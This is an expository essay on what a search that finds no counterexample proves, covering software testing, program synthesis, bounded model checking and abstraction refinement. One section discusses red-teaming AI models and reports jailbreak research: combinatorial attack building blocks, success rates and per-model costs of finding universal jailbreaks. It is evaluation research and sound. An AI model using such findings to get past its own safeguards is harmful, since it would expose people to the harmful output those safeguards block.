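# When no counterexample is found: bounded search, sound proof and red-team evidence about AI models

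## What it means to accept a claim because nothing refuted it

People often decide whether to accept a program, a controller or an AI model for use by trying to break it. Programmers run tests. Chip designers check a circuit with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. AI companies employ people to try to get a new model to give instructions for a chemical weapon. The same terms apply to all of these methods. The *candidate* is the program, controller or model being considered for acceptance. A *counterexample* is an input or run on which the claimed property fails, and a *falsifier* is any procedure that searches for counterexamples, such as a test set, a solver or a team of hired attackers. A *clean result* is the outcome of a search that found no counterexample. How strongly it supports accepting the candidate depends first on why the search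 ended.

### Covering every case, or stopping

One counterexample refutes a claim of the form "for every input, the property holds". Finding no counterexample establishes the claim only if the tester tried every input or an argument shows that the property holds for the rest. Otherwise, the search stopped because time, money or ideas ran out, and a counterexample may exist among the untested inputs.

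In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. A circuit for 8-bit integers has only 65,536 pairs, which would take a few seconds at the same speed. If the 8-bit circuit passes on every pair, that proves it multiplies correctly, provided it behaves the same way every time. But a full week of testing the 27-bit circuit covers only about one pair in a million, so even if it passes every test, the untested pairs may include whole classes of critical multiplications.

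The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester who tries all of a function's finitely many inputs has proved the function correct. Dijkstra's often-repeated claim that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Even when a function has infinitely many inputs, tests prove the claim for the inputs tested. A calendar function that passes on every date within 10,000 years of today (some 7.3 million dates) is correct on those dates, and few users will need any others.

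A claim can be shown to hold in every case without trying each one. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra advised programmers to study a program's internal structure and show by reasoning that if certain cases work, the others must work too. Solvers automate part of that reasoning. In the method described in course notes from the University of Washington, one writes down the property, negates it, and has the solver search for an input that satisfies the negation. If the solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, it also returns such an input, which is a counterexample to the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists. For example, if a solver searches for an integer x whose double differs from x + x and returns "unsat", that result covers infinitely many integers.

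Such a proof establishes only what is in the *specification*, the precise statement of the property and of the inputs over which it must hold. The same notes show how easy it is to get a specification wrong. Someone wants a constant c such that c·x = x + x for every integer x, but asks the solver for any c and x that satisfy the equation. It returns c = 0 and x = 0, which satisfies the equation but isn't the constant they wanted. With "for every x" in the query, it returns c = 2. The right specification for a multiplier is a line of arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable line for "gives no useful help with a chemical weapon". Testers of AI models therefore rely on human or automated graders, and a result can look clean because a grader missed a failure.

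### Refuted, proved, unresolved

A search can therefore have three outcomes. A counterexample *refutes* the claim, an argument that covers every input *proves* it, and anything else leaves it *unresolved*, however long the search ran. Much of the confusion about searches that find no counterexample comes from reporting unresolved claims as proved.

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) penalizes that mistake heavily. Under the rules in its *Call for Participation*, each tool receives a program and a specification and must answer TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN within 15 minutes of processor time. A crash or a time-out counts as UNKNOWN. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 61 tools and 36,402 tasks for C programs in the 2026 edition.

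| Verdict | Answer in the competition | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | FALSE | +1 | −16 |
| Proved | TRUE | +2 | −32 |
| Unresolved | UNKNOWN | 0 | 0 |

A tool that answered TRUE whenever it timed out would have to be right on 16 of every 17 programs to break even. In many categories it would also have to supply a witness, a machine-readable justification that a second tool checks, and a search that stops before finishing doesn't produce one.

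*Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (2024), which covers checkers for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, scores conjectures separately from established answers. A tool that reports a faulty program as correct loses 16 points if it presents the answer as established, but only 1 if it presents it as a conjecture. If the program is correct, the tool gains 2 points for an established answer and 1 for a conjecture. Presenting the answer as established therefore has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 15 in 16.

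SV-COMP links these errors to two standard terms. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate for which the stated property fails, so a missed bug is a sign of unsoundness. It is *complete* if it never reports a violation in a candidate that has none, so a false alarm is a sign of incompleteness. Some authors also require a complete checker to reach a verdict on every correct candidate. Ordinary testing is good at avoiding false alarms, since a program that fails on a legitimate input really has failed. But accepting whatever passes the tests is unsound as long as some untested input might fail. Automated methods also differ in what they require before accepting a program. Abstraction refinement requires a proof, whereas counterexample-guided synthesis accepts a program as soon as its checker finds nothing wrong, so its acceptance is only as reliable as that checker.

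### Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations

The falsifiers for AI models are mostly people and other AI models. *Red-teaming* began in military exercises. In computer security, *AVISE* (2026) explains, it means simulating an adversary's attack on a system to expose its weaknesses. Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to obtain harmful output, often with a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the leading companies use both in-house teams and outside specialists before a release and summarise the findings in a *system card*, a public document about the model. The paper objects that many of these summaries are terse and give outsiders little or no chance to reproduce the work. This is a serious gap when a team reports that it found no harmful output, because readers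 who do not know how long the team searched, or with what tools, cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could cause a particular harm at all. Testers assemble tasks that stand in for the harm, such as virology or hacking problems, and compare the model's score with a threshold. The claim under test is "the model cannot do X", so a counterexample is a success at X. Both developers and outsiders run these evaluations. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published evaluations of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

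*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for Google DeepMind, uses capability evaluations to find out whether safeguards are necessary and red-teaming to find out whether they suffice. Either kind of evidence can go into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An "inability" case rests on low capability scores, while a "red teamed" case rests on how hard the attackers found it to get past the safeguards.

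Shah and colleagues also state the inference behind the second argument, that if the developer's own people cannot cause harm with the model, outsiders will not manage it either. They call this naive, chiefly because an outsider may put in much more effort. They propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them, and separating the team from the people who built the safeguards so that the two do not share blind spots. If a red team with those advantages finds no way to cause harm, that is better evidence than the same result from a team without them, but it still leaves the claim unresolved. Shah and colleagues concede that relating the measured difficulty of an attack to the overall risk needs more research.

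Developers sometimes acknowledge that their tests have not settled whether a model is dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company deployed one of these models, Claude Opus 4, under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. The uncertainty is harder to word clearly when a developer decides that a model does not cross a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research and development, but added a caveat about confidently ruling that out.

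### "Never", "rarely" and "not cheaply"

A decision to release a model can rest on quite different claims about an unwanted behaviour X:

- The model never does X.
- The model does X at most at rate p in this use.
- Getting X from the model costs an attacker at least so much effort.

The "never" claim has the same form as the claim about the multiplier but covers far more inputs. Testing a sample of them can refute the claim quickly but cannot prove it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Even under restrictive rules for combining them, they counted more than 100 million combinations. Paired with the study's 360 harmful requests, that makes over 36 billion prompts per model, and the team could run only a tiny sample. The count also leaves out every attack that adapts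 to the model's replies. And because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a prompt once and comply when the same prompt is repeated.

A rate claim survives an occasional failure, but it means nothing until it specifies which inputs count as "this use" and what counts as one trial. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts even from the attack family that worked best against it, but warns against taking comfort in the percentages. An attacking model found the failures within days without a human expert, and successful attacks worked in their first one or two steps. An 11% failure rate is more serious when an attacker can keep trying than when a user might stumble on the behaviour. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.89^10, about 69%.

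The effort claim is usually the relevant one for deliberate misuse. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in some domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026 they put the average cost of finding one by random search at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models they give only a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists, and they state that the result does not guarantee security.

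That lower bound applies to an attacker who uses their tools and their method, and the method matters a great deal. Of 1,000 combinations drawn at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then built 500 combinations from the same components, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A claim about how much effort an attack takes is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacker, and an attack that takes less effort refutes it even if the model's behaviour has not changed.

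The "never" claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. A statement like "our red team found no universal jailbreak" is evidence about what the team's search effort found. A reader who concludes from it that no such jailbreak exists is treating an unresolved verdict as a proof.

### How much support a failed search gives

Dijkstra's remark makes clear that a search is not a proof just because it found no counterexample, but it leaves open how much such a search should raise confidence. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and held that only a convincing proof significantly raises confidence in a program.

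Dijkstra's main reason was that testers reach a negligible fraction of the inputs. That is decisive against a claim that a failure never happens, but much weaker against a claim about how often it happens. A pollster need not interview half the country, because the quality of her estimate depends on how many people she asks and how she picks them. Dijkstra came close to this point when he noted that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of all possible products in its lifetime. He demanded that every product be right because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will need. A tester can still learn something about a stable and familiar stream of inputs by sampling from it, but Dijkstra's demand applies when a user is searching for an input that fails.

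He also argued from size. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about p^N. With 1,000 components, 99% confidence in each gives the whole program about a 0.004% chance of being correct, while 99.99% gives about 90%. The argument shows that we need very high confidence in each part of a large system. Whether testing can supply that confidence depends on how much testing is done. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that this amount can be calculated for red-team evaluations, and that current benchmarks are large enough for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

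## Program synthesis: exhaustive search inside a chosen bound

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification of what it must do. The problem can be written as ∃P ∀x S(P, x), meaning that there is a program P that satisfies the specification S for every input x. This is hard to solve directly because P must work on every x. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, splits the work into two searches. A *synthesiser* searches for a program that works on a short list of inputs, and a *checker* searches for an input on which that program fails. If the checker finds one, CEGIS adds it to the list and runs the synthesiser again. If the checker finds none, CEGIS accepts the program.

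### The loop on a small example

Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a system called Sketch that works this way. The programmer writes most of a program and leaves a hole, written "??", for each integer constant that the system should fill in. The specification is also code, either assertions or a slow but simple reference program that the finished one must match. In the smallest example, the program sets y to x times ?? and asserts that y equals x + x. A run could go as follows:

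1. The loop starts with one random input, say x = 0.
2. The synthesiser searches for a constant c with c·0 = 0 + 0. Any constant will do, and it returns c = 7.
3. The checker searches for an x with 7x ≠ x + x. It returns x = 1, where the program gives 7 instead of 2.
4. The list is now 0 and 1, and the only constant that works on both is 2.
5. The checker searches for an x with 2x ≠ x + x and finds none. The loop returns the program "x times 2".

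A single counterexample, x = 1, eliminated every wrong constant. This is why the loop can be much faster than a general solver for formulas with both quantifiers. Solar-Lezama gave four synthesis problems to one such solver, the winner of a 2006 competition. The solver took 94 seconds on the easiest, which Sketch solved in 0.1 seconds, and solved none of the other three.

The loop can also end when the synthesiser finds no program that works on the whole list, which rules out every candidate under consideration. Accepting a program means claiming that it also works on inputs that were never on the list, and only the checker can support that claim.

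### What acceptance means in Sketch

Sketch's checker is a bounded model checker. It limits the size of the inputs and the number of times each loop may repeat, translates the program into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for a failing input. The search is exhaustive within those limits, so if it finds no failing input, the program is proven to meet its specification for every input up to the bound. Solar-Lezama states that the guarantee does not extend beyond the bound.

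Many of Solar-Lezama's test problems manipulate 32-bit words, and checking all 32-bit words covers every possible input. But for most of the problems with integers, the checker tried only the values from 0 to 8. For a fast method of multiplying large numbers, it tried only four-digit numbers, with each digit limited to two bits. The integer programs that passed were correct in general, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by examining them by hand. Sketch also checked a queue on every sequence of up to N operations, which he calls very good but not the same as verifying the queue.

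The number of inputs on the synthesiser's list is separate from the bound. Solar-Lezama's *bounded observation hypothesis* is that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs is enough to determine a correct program. For example, code that removes an element from a linked list has one common case (an element in the middle) and a few edge cases, such as the first element, the last element, and a list with only one element. A program that handles all of these probably handles every list.

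His most impressive example is a fast implementation of the encryption standard AES, which looks up values in large tables. Sketch had to fill in more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each, and did so after analysing only about 600 candidates (his detailed account gives 655 passes through the loop). Across his other test problems, the number of passes grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. On his fitted line, a sketch with 2^300 possible completions needs about 22 passes.

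The few-inputs hypothesis, which explains how Sketch finds a program so quickly, can fail. One test problem was to add two 4-bit numbers using a single table with every entry blank. Each input revealed only one entry, so the loop had to go through all of them. This only slowed the loop, because Sketch doesn't rely on the hypothesis when accepting a program. In the AES run, the solver spent about 13 minutes producing candidates and 66 minutes checking them. Without the checking, the table would have been known to work on only several hundred of an astronomical number of inputs.

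That protection disappears if someone substitutes a weaker checker. Solar-Lezama took the idea of the loop from abstraction refinement but dropped the requirement of a proof. He counts it as an advantage that the loop accepts any off-the-shelf checking procedure, including "incomplete but highly scalable" ones such as automated test generation. (By "incomplete" he means that they can miss failures, which in SV-COMP's terms makes them unsound.) Jha and Seshia (2017), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish two kinds of query to a checker. A *correctness query* must return a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so an answer without one is a proof. A *counterexample query* returns a counterexample if the checker can find one, so an empty answer means only that the checker didn't find any. They define CEGIS using the counterexample query. A program produced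 by a CEGIS loop may therefore have been proved correct or only tested.

### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the task is again to double a number, but the synthesiser may now use remainders as well as multiplication, and the checker covers the inputs from 0 to 15. The program "2x modulo 32" doubles x and keeps the remainder on division by 32. It passes because the largest double in this range is 30, so taking the remainder changes nothing. At x = 16 it returns 0 instead of 32. A programmer could make the same mistake by storing the result in five bits.

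The checker's result was correct, because the program is correct on inputs from 0 to 15. Raising the bound exposes the error in this program, but others like it would still pass. For any bound N, the program "2x modulo 2(N + 1)" is correct from 0 to N and returns 0 at N + 1.

A checker that proves the specification for all integers would reject every one of these programs. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes the same loop with such a checker. One of its example specifications requires that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and that f(x, y) is at least x. The program "if x ≥ y then x, else y" satisfies it, and a solver for integer arithmetic can confirm this for every pair of integers.

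The table compares three checkers on the doubling task. The last one draws ten inputs at random from 0 to 99.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | Result for "2x modulo 32" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all integers | The program doubles every integer | Rejects it |
| Exhaustive check of 0 to 15 | The program doubles 0 to 15 | Accepts it |
| Ten random tests from 0 to 99 | The program doubles the numbers drawn | Almost certainly rejects it |

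The random tests do better than the exhaustive check here. They would miss the error only if all ten landed below 16, and the chance of that is 0.16^10, or about one in 90 million. But if a program doubles every number correctly except 7, the exhaustive check will always catch the error, while ten random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Exhaustive checking within a bound is therefore not simply stronger than sampling, because it covers every input inside the bound but gives no direct evidence about those outside it, whereas sampling gives weaker evidence across a wider range.

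### How the choice of counterexample affects the loop

A bounded checker also limits what the synthesiser can learn. Because the checker never returns x = 16, the synthesiser can't use that input to rule out "2x modulo 32". Jha and Seshia studied what a CEGIS loop can learn when the checker returns only certain kinds of counterexample. They focused mainly on infinite families of candidate programs, where the loop might never settle on the right one.

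In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) prove that smallest counterexamples don't enlarge the set of problems the loop can solve, even though they can seem more useful than others. They give the example of learning a rectangle on a grid, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), starting from the guess that every point is inside. If the checker always returns the wrongly included point nearest the centre, it can return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which fix the four sides. A point hundreds of units away would seem to reveal far less. But given any counterexample, the synthesiser can submit specially made candidates to find out whether a smaller one exists, and repeat this until it reaches the smallest. This may take many extra queries, which the theorem doesn't count because it concerns only what the loop can eventually learn.

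Jha and Seshia prove in the 2017 paper that a fixed limit on the size of counterexamples reduces what the loop can learn. A variation on one of their examples shows why. Suppose a system should permit either every whole number or every whole number except one, and the synthesiser also receives a stream of permitted numbers. The synthesiser proposes "permit everything". If the forbidden number is 5,000 and the checker reports only failures below 1,000, the checker never returns a counterexample. The stream doesn't help, because every permitted number is consistent with the wrong answer. A checker without the limit would return 5,000, and the synthesiser would then know which number to forbid.

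Another checker looks for failures only among cases smaller than the largest correct example seen so far. The idea comes from industry, where engineers often simulate a system for about as long as its known good runs last. Suppose the correct rule is "permit 0 to 100" and the candidate permits 0 to 200. Every wrongly permitted number is larger than every correct example, so this checker never finds one. It does help on some other problems when the synthesiser has limited memory, because its answers then carry information about examples the synthesiser could not store. With unlimited memory, the checker loses that benefit but still misses failures like those above.

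### When a bounded check proves the unbounded claim

In the first doubling example, the candidates all had the form "x times a constant c". Checking x = 1 is enough to prove such a program correct for every integer, because only c = 2 passes. "2x modulo 32" could pass the check in the second example only because that example allowed remainders. A bounded check can therefore prove an unbounded claim if we know enough about the program's structure.

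Bounded model checking uses a general version of this idea. It searches for a violation within the first k steps of a system that moves from state to state, such as a chip or a communication protocol. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues describe how a user raises k until the search finds a violation, the problem becomes too hard for the solver, or k reaches a *completeness threshold*. A completeness threshold is any number such that, if no violation exists within that many steps, none exists at all. In the terms of the previous section, the claim is refuted, unresolved or proved, respectively.

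A bounded search that finds no bad state can prove that none ever occurs, provided it covers enough steps. Each state the system can reach has a shortest route from the start, and the longest of these routes gives one threshold, because any reachable bad state must turn up within that many steps. For example, suppose a five-bit counter starts at 0, adds 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 31. Searches of up to 30 steps find no counterexample to the claim that it never shows 31, but a search of 31 steps does. The longest of the shortest routes is also 31 steps, so if a search of that length had found no counterexample, it would have proved the claim.

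Thresholds can be enormous. Each extra bit doubles the length of the counter's cycle, and a 64-bit counter needs about 18 quintillion steps. Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as settling the claim itself, because the smallest threshold is 0 if the claim is true and the length of the shortest violation if it is false. Clarke and colleagues therefore compute safe overestimates. They note that these are sometimes small enough to use, but that people normally use bounded model checking to find bugs and not to prove their absence. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, describe the search for small thresholds as still active more than a decade after the technique began.

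A program that handles arrays of any length has infinitely many states, so the longest shortest route is generally infinite. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, therefore define a threshold as a set of inputs such that if the property holds for every input in the set, it holds for all inputs. Their example is a program that sorts an array and then reads one of its elements. They want to show that it never accesses memory outside the array, whatever the array's size.

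With one choice of the program's constants, checking arrays of size 2 is enough to establish memory safety for larger arrays too. The sorting loop compares each element with the next and stops a fixed distance before the end of the array. If that distance were too short, the loop would run past the end at size 2 just as it would at size 2,000. The program's final read is of element 0, which exists in every array it sorts. The check doesn't show that the array ends up in the right order.

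Such a threshold also frees computing time for other parts of the program. Suppose the program also handles a list of any length, and there is time to check all arrays and lists up to size 10. Reinhard and colleagues suggest that fixing the array at size 2 might leave time to check lists up to size 15. The guarantees for the list and for the whole program would still be bounded.

A similar result exists for some networks of identical processes. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes a *cutoff*, a number of processes for which checking networks up to that size proves the property for networks of every size. The result is a small-model theorem, which guarantees that if any violation exists, a small one exists. Each such theorem applies only to systems with the structure its proof assumes.

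### The small-scope hypothesis

Most people who check a program on small inputs have no such theorem and rely instead on the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that testing a program on all inputs within some small size reveals a high proportion of its errors. Reinhard and colleagues warn that bounded proofs can give "a false sense of correctness" because no formal guarantee supports this intuition.

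Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, tested the hypothesis on 20 competition programs. In answer-set programming, the programmer writes logical rules describing what counts as a solution, and a solver finds the solutions. They made up to 300 faulty versions of each program by introducing one small random error, such as deleting a rule or replacing "greater than" with "at least". They then compared each faulty version with the original on every valid input of a given *scope*, meaning the number of distinct objects the input may mention.

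For a program that finds which points in a network are connected, a scope of 1 caught 25% of the faulty versions, a scope of 2 caught 96%, and a scope of 3 caught all of them. For a map-colouring program, a scope of 4 caught 95%. Many of the versions that escaped were not really faulty, because the change affected a redundant part of the program and did not alter its output. The team concluded that a rather small scope is enough to catch the errors they had introduced.

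In the same data, reducing the scope by one could make the check miss most errors. A program for a labyrinth puzzle had 293 faulty versions. At a scope of 7, an exhaustive check of at least 8.7 trillion inputs caught only 7% of the faulty versions, while at a scope of 8 it caught 94%. For a program about the puzzle game Sokoban, the catch rate was 60% at scopes of 4 and 5, 84% at 6 and 7, and 94% at 8. A catch rate that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that the scope is large enough, which is why the team also examined a sample of the uncaught versions by hand.

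Oetsch and colleagues also prove that, even for a simple class of these programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether passing all tests of scope n implies that a program is correct. Thresholds may still exist for particular programs or narrower classes. As a rule of thumb, they found that a suitable scope was usually slightly larger than the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule.

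Their experiment has a weakness as evidence about real software, because the errors were single small changes. The team assumed, following earlier testing research, that tests good at catching simple errors usually catch complicated ones too. A check from 0 to 15 completely misses "2x modulo 32", which is a fairly simple error.

### Is there a small scope for prompts?

For a language model, a completeness threshold would be a set of prompts such that acceptable behaviour on all of them guarantees acceptable behaviour on every prompt. The theorems above don't provide one, because they depend on knowing how a system moves between states, or on a loop that treats arrays of every size the same way. A trained network has no comparable line of code that would let us infer its response to a long prompt from its responses to short ones.

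Exhaustive checking doesn't get far either. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token prompts, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Trying all four-token prompts would take more than three million years, and many jailbreaks are far longer than four tokens.

A tester could instead define the scope as, for example, all combinations of a fixed set of attack techniques. Even with only Timm and colleagues' 67 building blocks, this would be a very large test. If every combination failed, the result would apply only to those techniques, and an attack built from a 68th would fall outside the tested scope, like x = 16. The result would also be weaker than that of a bounded check in Sketch, because a model's response to the same prompt can vary.

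An empirical small-scope hypothesis for prompts is easier to imagine. It would hold that most of a model's failures can be triggered by a short or simple prompt. Researchers could test it much as Oetsch and colleagues did, by training known faults into many copies of a model and measuring how the share of faults they catch grows as prompts get longer or more complex. They would need to keep increasing the length or complexity well after the curve seemed to flatten, since the Sokoban curve flattened twice and then rose again.

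## Abstraction refinement: acceptance by proof

A bounded check covers part of a system in full detail, whereas abstraction covers the whole system in less detail. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the second approach for hardware designs, where the main obstacle is *state explosion*. A state is a snapshot of every value the system stores, so a chip with 500 one-bit latches can have up to 2^500 states, a number with 151 digits. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, sorts the states into groups and treats each group as one state of a smaller *abstract model*. It then works in a loop:

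1. Group the states and build the abstract model.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, accept the system and stop.
3. If the checker returns a counterexample, test whether the real system can produce it. If it can, report the failure and stop.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split a group so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

The first grouping comes from the conditions written in the program and the specification. Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, which can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a group because each condition is either true for both or false for both.

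### A traffic light with two states

The paper's smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always returns to red, however long it has been running. Suppose we merge green and yellow into a single state called "go". The abstract model has a transition from one group to another whenever at least one state in the first group has a transition to at least one state in the second. The three real transitions therefore become:

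- red to green becomes red to go
- green to yellow becomes go to go
- yellow to red becomes go to red

The abstract light can repeat the transition from "go" to "go" forever. The run "red, go, go, go, …" never returns to red, so the property fails on the abstract model. The real light has no such run, because it can pass from green to yellow only once before it must turn red. The counterexample is spurious, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

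In this case the split restores the original system, so the grouping saved nothing. But we can prove a different property, that the light never stays red for two steps in a row, without separating green from yellow. In the abstract model, the only transition out of red leads to go, so the property holds there and therefore also holds for the real light.

### Why the proof carries over

That conclusion relies on Theorem 1 of Clarke and colleagues. If the abstract model M̂ satisfies a property φ of the right kind, then the real system M also satisfies φ (M̂ ⊨ φ implies M ⊨ φ).

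If a property of single runs holds for every run of the abstract model, it also holds for every run of the real system. Replacing each state in a real run with its group gives a run of the abstract model, because the model starts wherever the real system can start and has a transition for every real transition. If the real run violated the property, the abstract run would too. Grumberg, in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, calls such a model an *over-approximation*, meaning that it has fewer states than the real system but all of the real system's behaviours, and possibly more.

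The theorem applies only if the property is *universal*, meaning that it is about all runs. Claims that a certain run exists don't carry over. For example, "some run stays away from red forever" is true of the merged light but false of the real one. The states in each group must also agree on every basic fact that the property mentions. If we had merged yellow with red, we couldn't say whether the light is red in the merged state.

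### Testing a counterexample and splitting a group

CEGAR tests an abstract counterexample by following it through the real system. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a program whose twelve states are grouped as 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. The checker returns a path that visits the four groups in order. From states 1, 2 and 3, the real program can reach 4, 5 and 6, and from those it can reach only state 9 in the third group. State 9 has no transition into the last group, so no real run follows the path.

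The checker found this path because state 7, which is in the same group as state 9, does have a transition into the last group. No run that follows the path reaches state 7, but the abstract model represents both states by the same group. Separating them removes the path. State 8 isn't involved in the error and could go with either state. The paper's method puts it with state 7.

The traffic light's counterexample is endless, so a tool can't follow it to the end. Clarke and colleagues prove that it is enough to check a limited number of passes around the repeating part, one more than the number of states in its smallest group. "Go" contains two states, so the tool checks whether the real light can spend three consecutive steps there. If it could, it would have to visit one of the two states twice, and it could then repeat that stretch forever. The real light can only go from green to yellow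 before leaving "go", so the counterexample isn't real.

They also prove that finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their tool uses a faster method that may create more groups than necessary. Extra groups make the abstract model larger and the next check slower, but they can't cause a wrong acceptance, because the refined model still contains every real behaviour.

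### What is provisional in the loop

The check in step 2 of CEGAR covers every run of the abstract model, including endless ones, so a success there proves the property for the real system. The common description of CEGAR as accepting whatever a bounded search failed to refute is therefore wrong. Each counterexample is provisional, and counts as a failure only after it is shown that the real system can produce it.

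Abstraction refinement is easy to confuse with counterexample-guided synthesis, which has a similar name and loop but can accept a candidate provisionally. Synthesis replaces the candidate after each counterexample, whereas abstraction refinement keeps the same candidate and makes its description more detailed each round.

### The Fujitsu processor

Clarke and colleagues' largest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. They used a version with about 500 latches and nearly 10,000 lines in their checker's input language. Two leading model checkers of the time failed on it, including one the team had improved to handle larger designs. CEGAR abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times, and found a subtle, previously unknown error. It was also faster than the improved checker on each of five smaller public designs. The gain was slight on three of them,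 but on the largest of the five, a PCI bus, CEGAR took less than a quarter of the time.

The Fujitsu result is evidence that the method can handle an industrial design, but because it is a refutation, it provides little evidence of how often the method can prove a large design correct. Fujitsu's engineers had also already cut the processor's description by hand from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600. Theorem 1 covers the automatic grouping but not this manual cut, so a property proved on the shortened design holds for the full one only if the engineers kept every behaviour that could violate it.

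### When the loop runs out of time

On a system with finitely many states, the loop must end. Each refinement splits a group, and no group can have fewer than one state, so in the worst case the abstract model becomes identical to the real system. Clarke and colleagues prove that their method therefore always reaches a verdict for properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, though this may take too long to be practical. Grumberg notes that their kind of implementation is feasible only for finite and moderately large systems, partly because testing a counterexample requires computing with the real system.

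If time runs out before the tool proves the claim or finds a real counterexample, the claim is unresolved. The tool may have eliminated hundreds of spurious counterexamples by then, but eliminating each one shows only that the real system can't fail in that particular way, and the next check might have found a real failure.

*ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit limit of this kind. The tool verifies C programs by replacing each function with a *contract*, a statement of what the function guarantees. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of a number between −100 and 100, and its contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. When the tool checks the rest of the program, it assumes the function can return any non-negative number. The contract is an over-approximation of the function, so the check may report a spurious failure in which the function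 returns 500. The tool then needs a stronger contract, such as "the result is between 0 and 100". If the new contract is too strong and guarantees a result above 0, a separate check of the function's own code fails on the input 0.

A language model proposes the contracts, and a conventional model checker determines whether both checks pass, so a bad proposal can waste a round but can't by itself get a faulty program accepted. The model checker normally examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, and a proof that relies on this limit is bounded. Where that isn't enough, the language model also proposes a condition meant to hold on every repetition, and the checker tries to prove it by induction.

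The tool runs up to five rounds of refinement and up to five more of a synthesis method. Depending on the language model, it verified 82% to 96% of 45 simple programs, but only two or three of six programs that parse X.509 security certificates. Pirzada and colleagues write that they declare a program inconclusive when the rounds run out, but their pseudocode can return only "verified" or "falsified", and it returns "falsified" in this case. A literal implementation would therefore report unresolved programs as refuted.

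An unfinished refinement can still be useful when the aim is to bound a probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar loop to tighten an upper bound, stopping when the bound reaches a target or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out first, the bound is still valid, but looser than the user wanted.

### What the proof assumes

A proof is about a model of the system, and someone has to get that model right. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which checks whether device drivers follow the rules for calling Windows. A driver runs only in response to the system around it, so the tool includes models of Windows and the rest of the driver's environment. If those models omit one of the ways Windows can call a driver, the proof doesn't cover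 calls of that kind.

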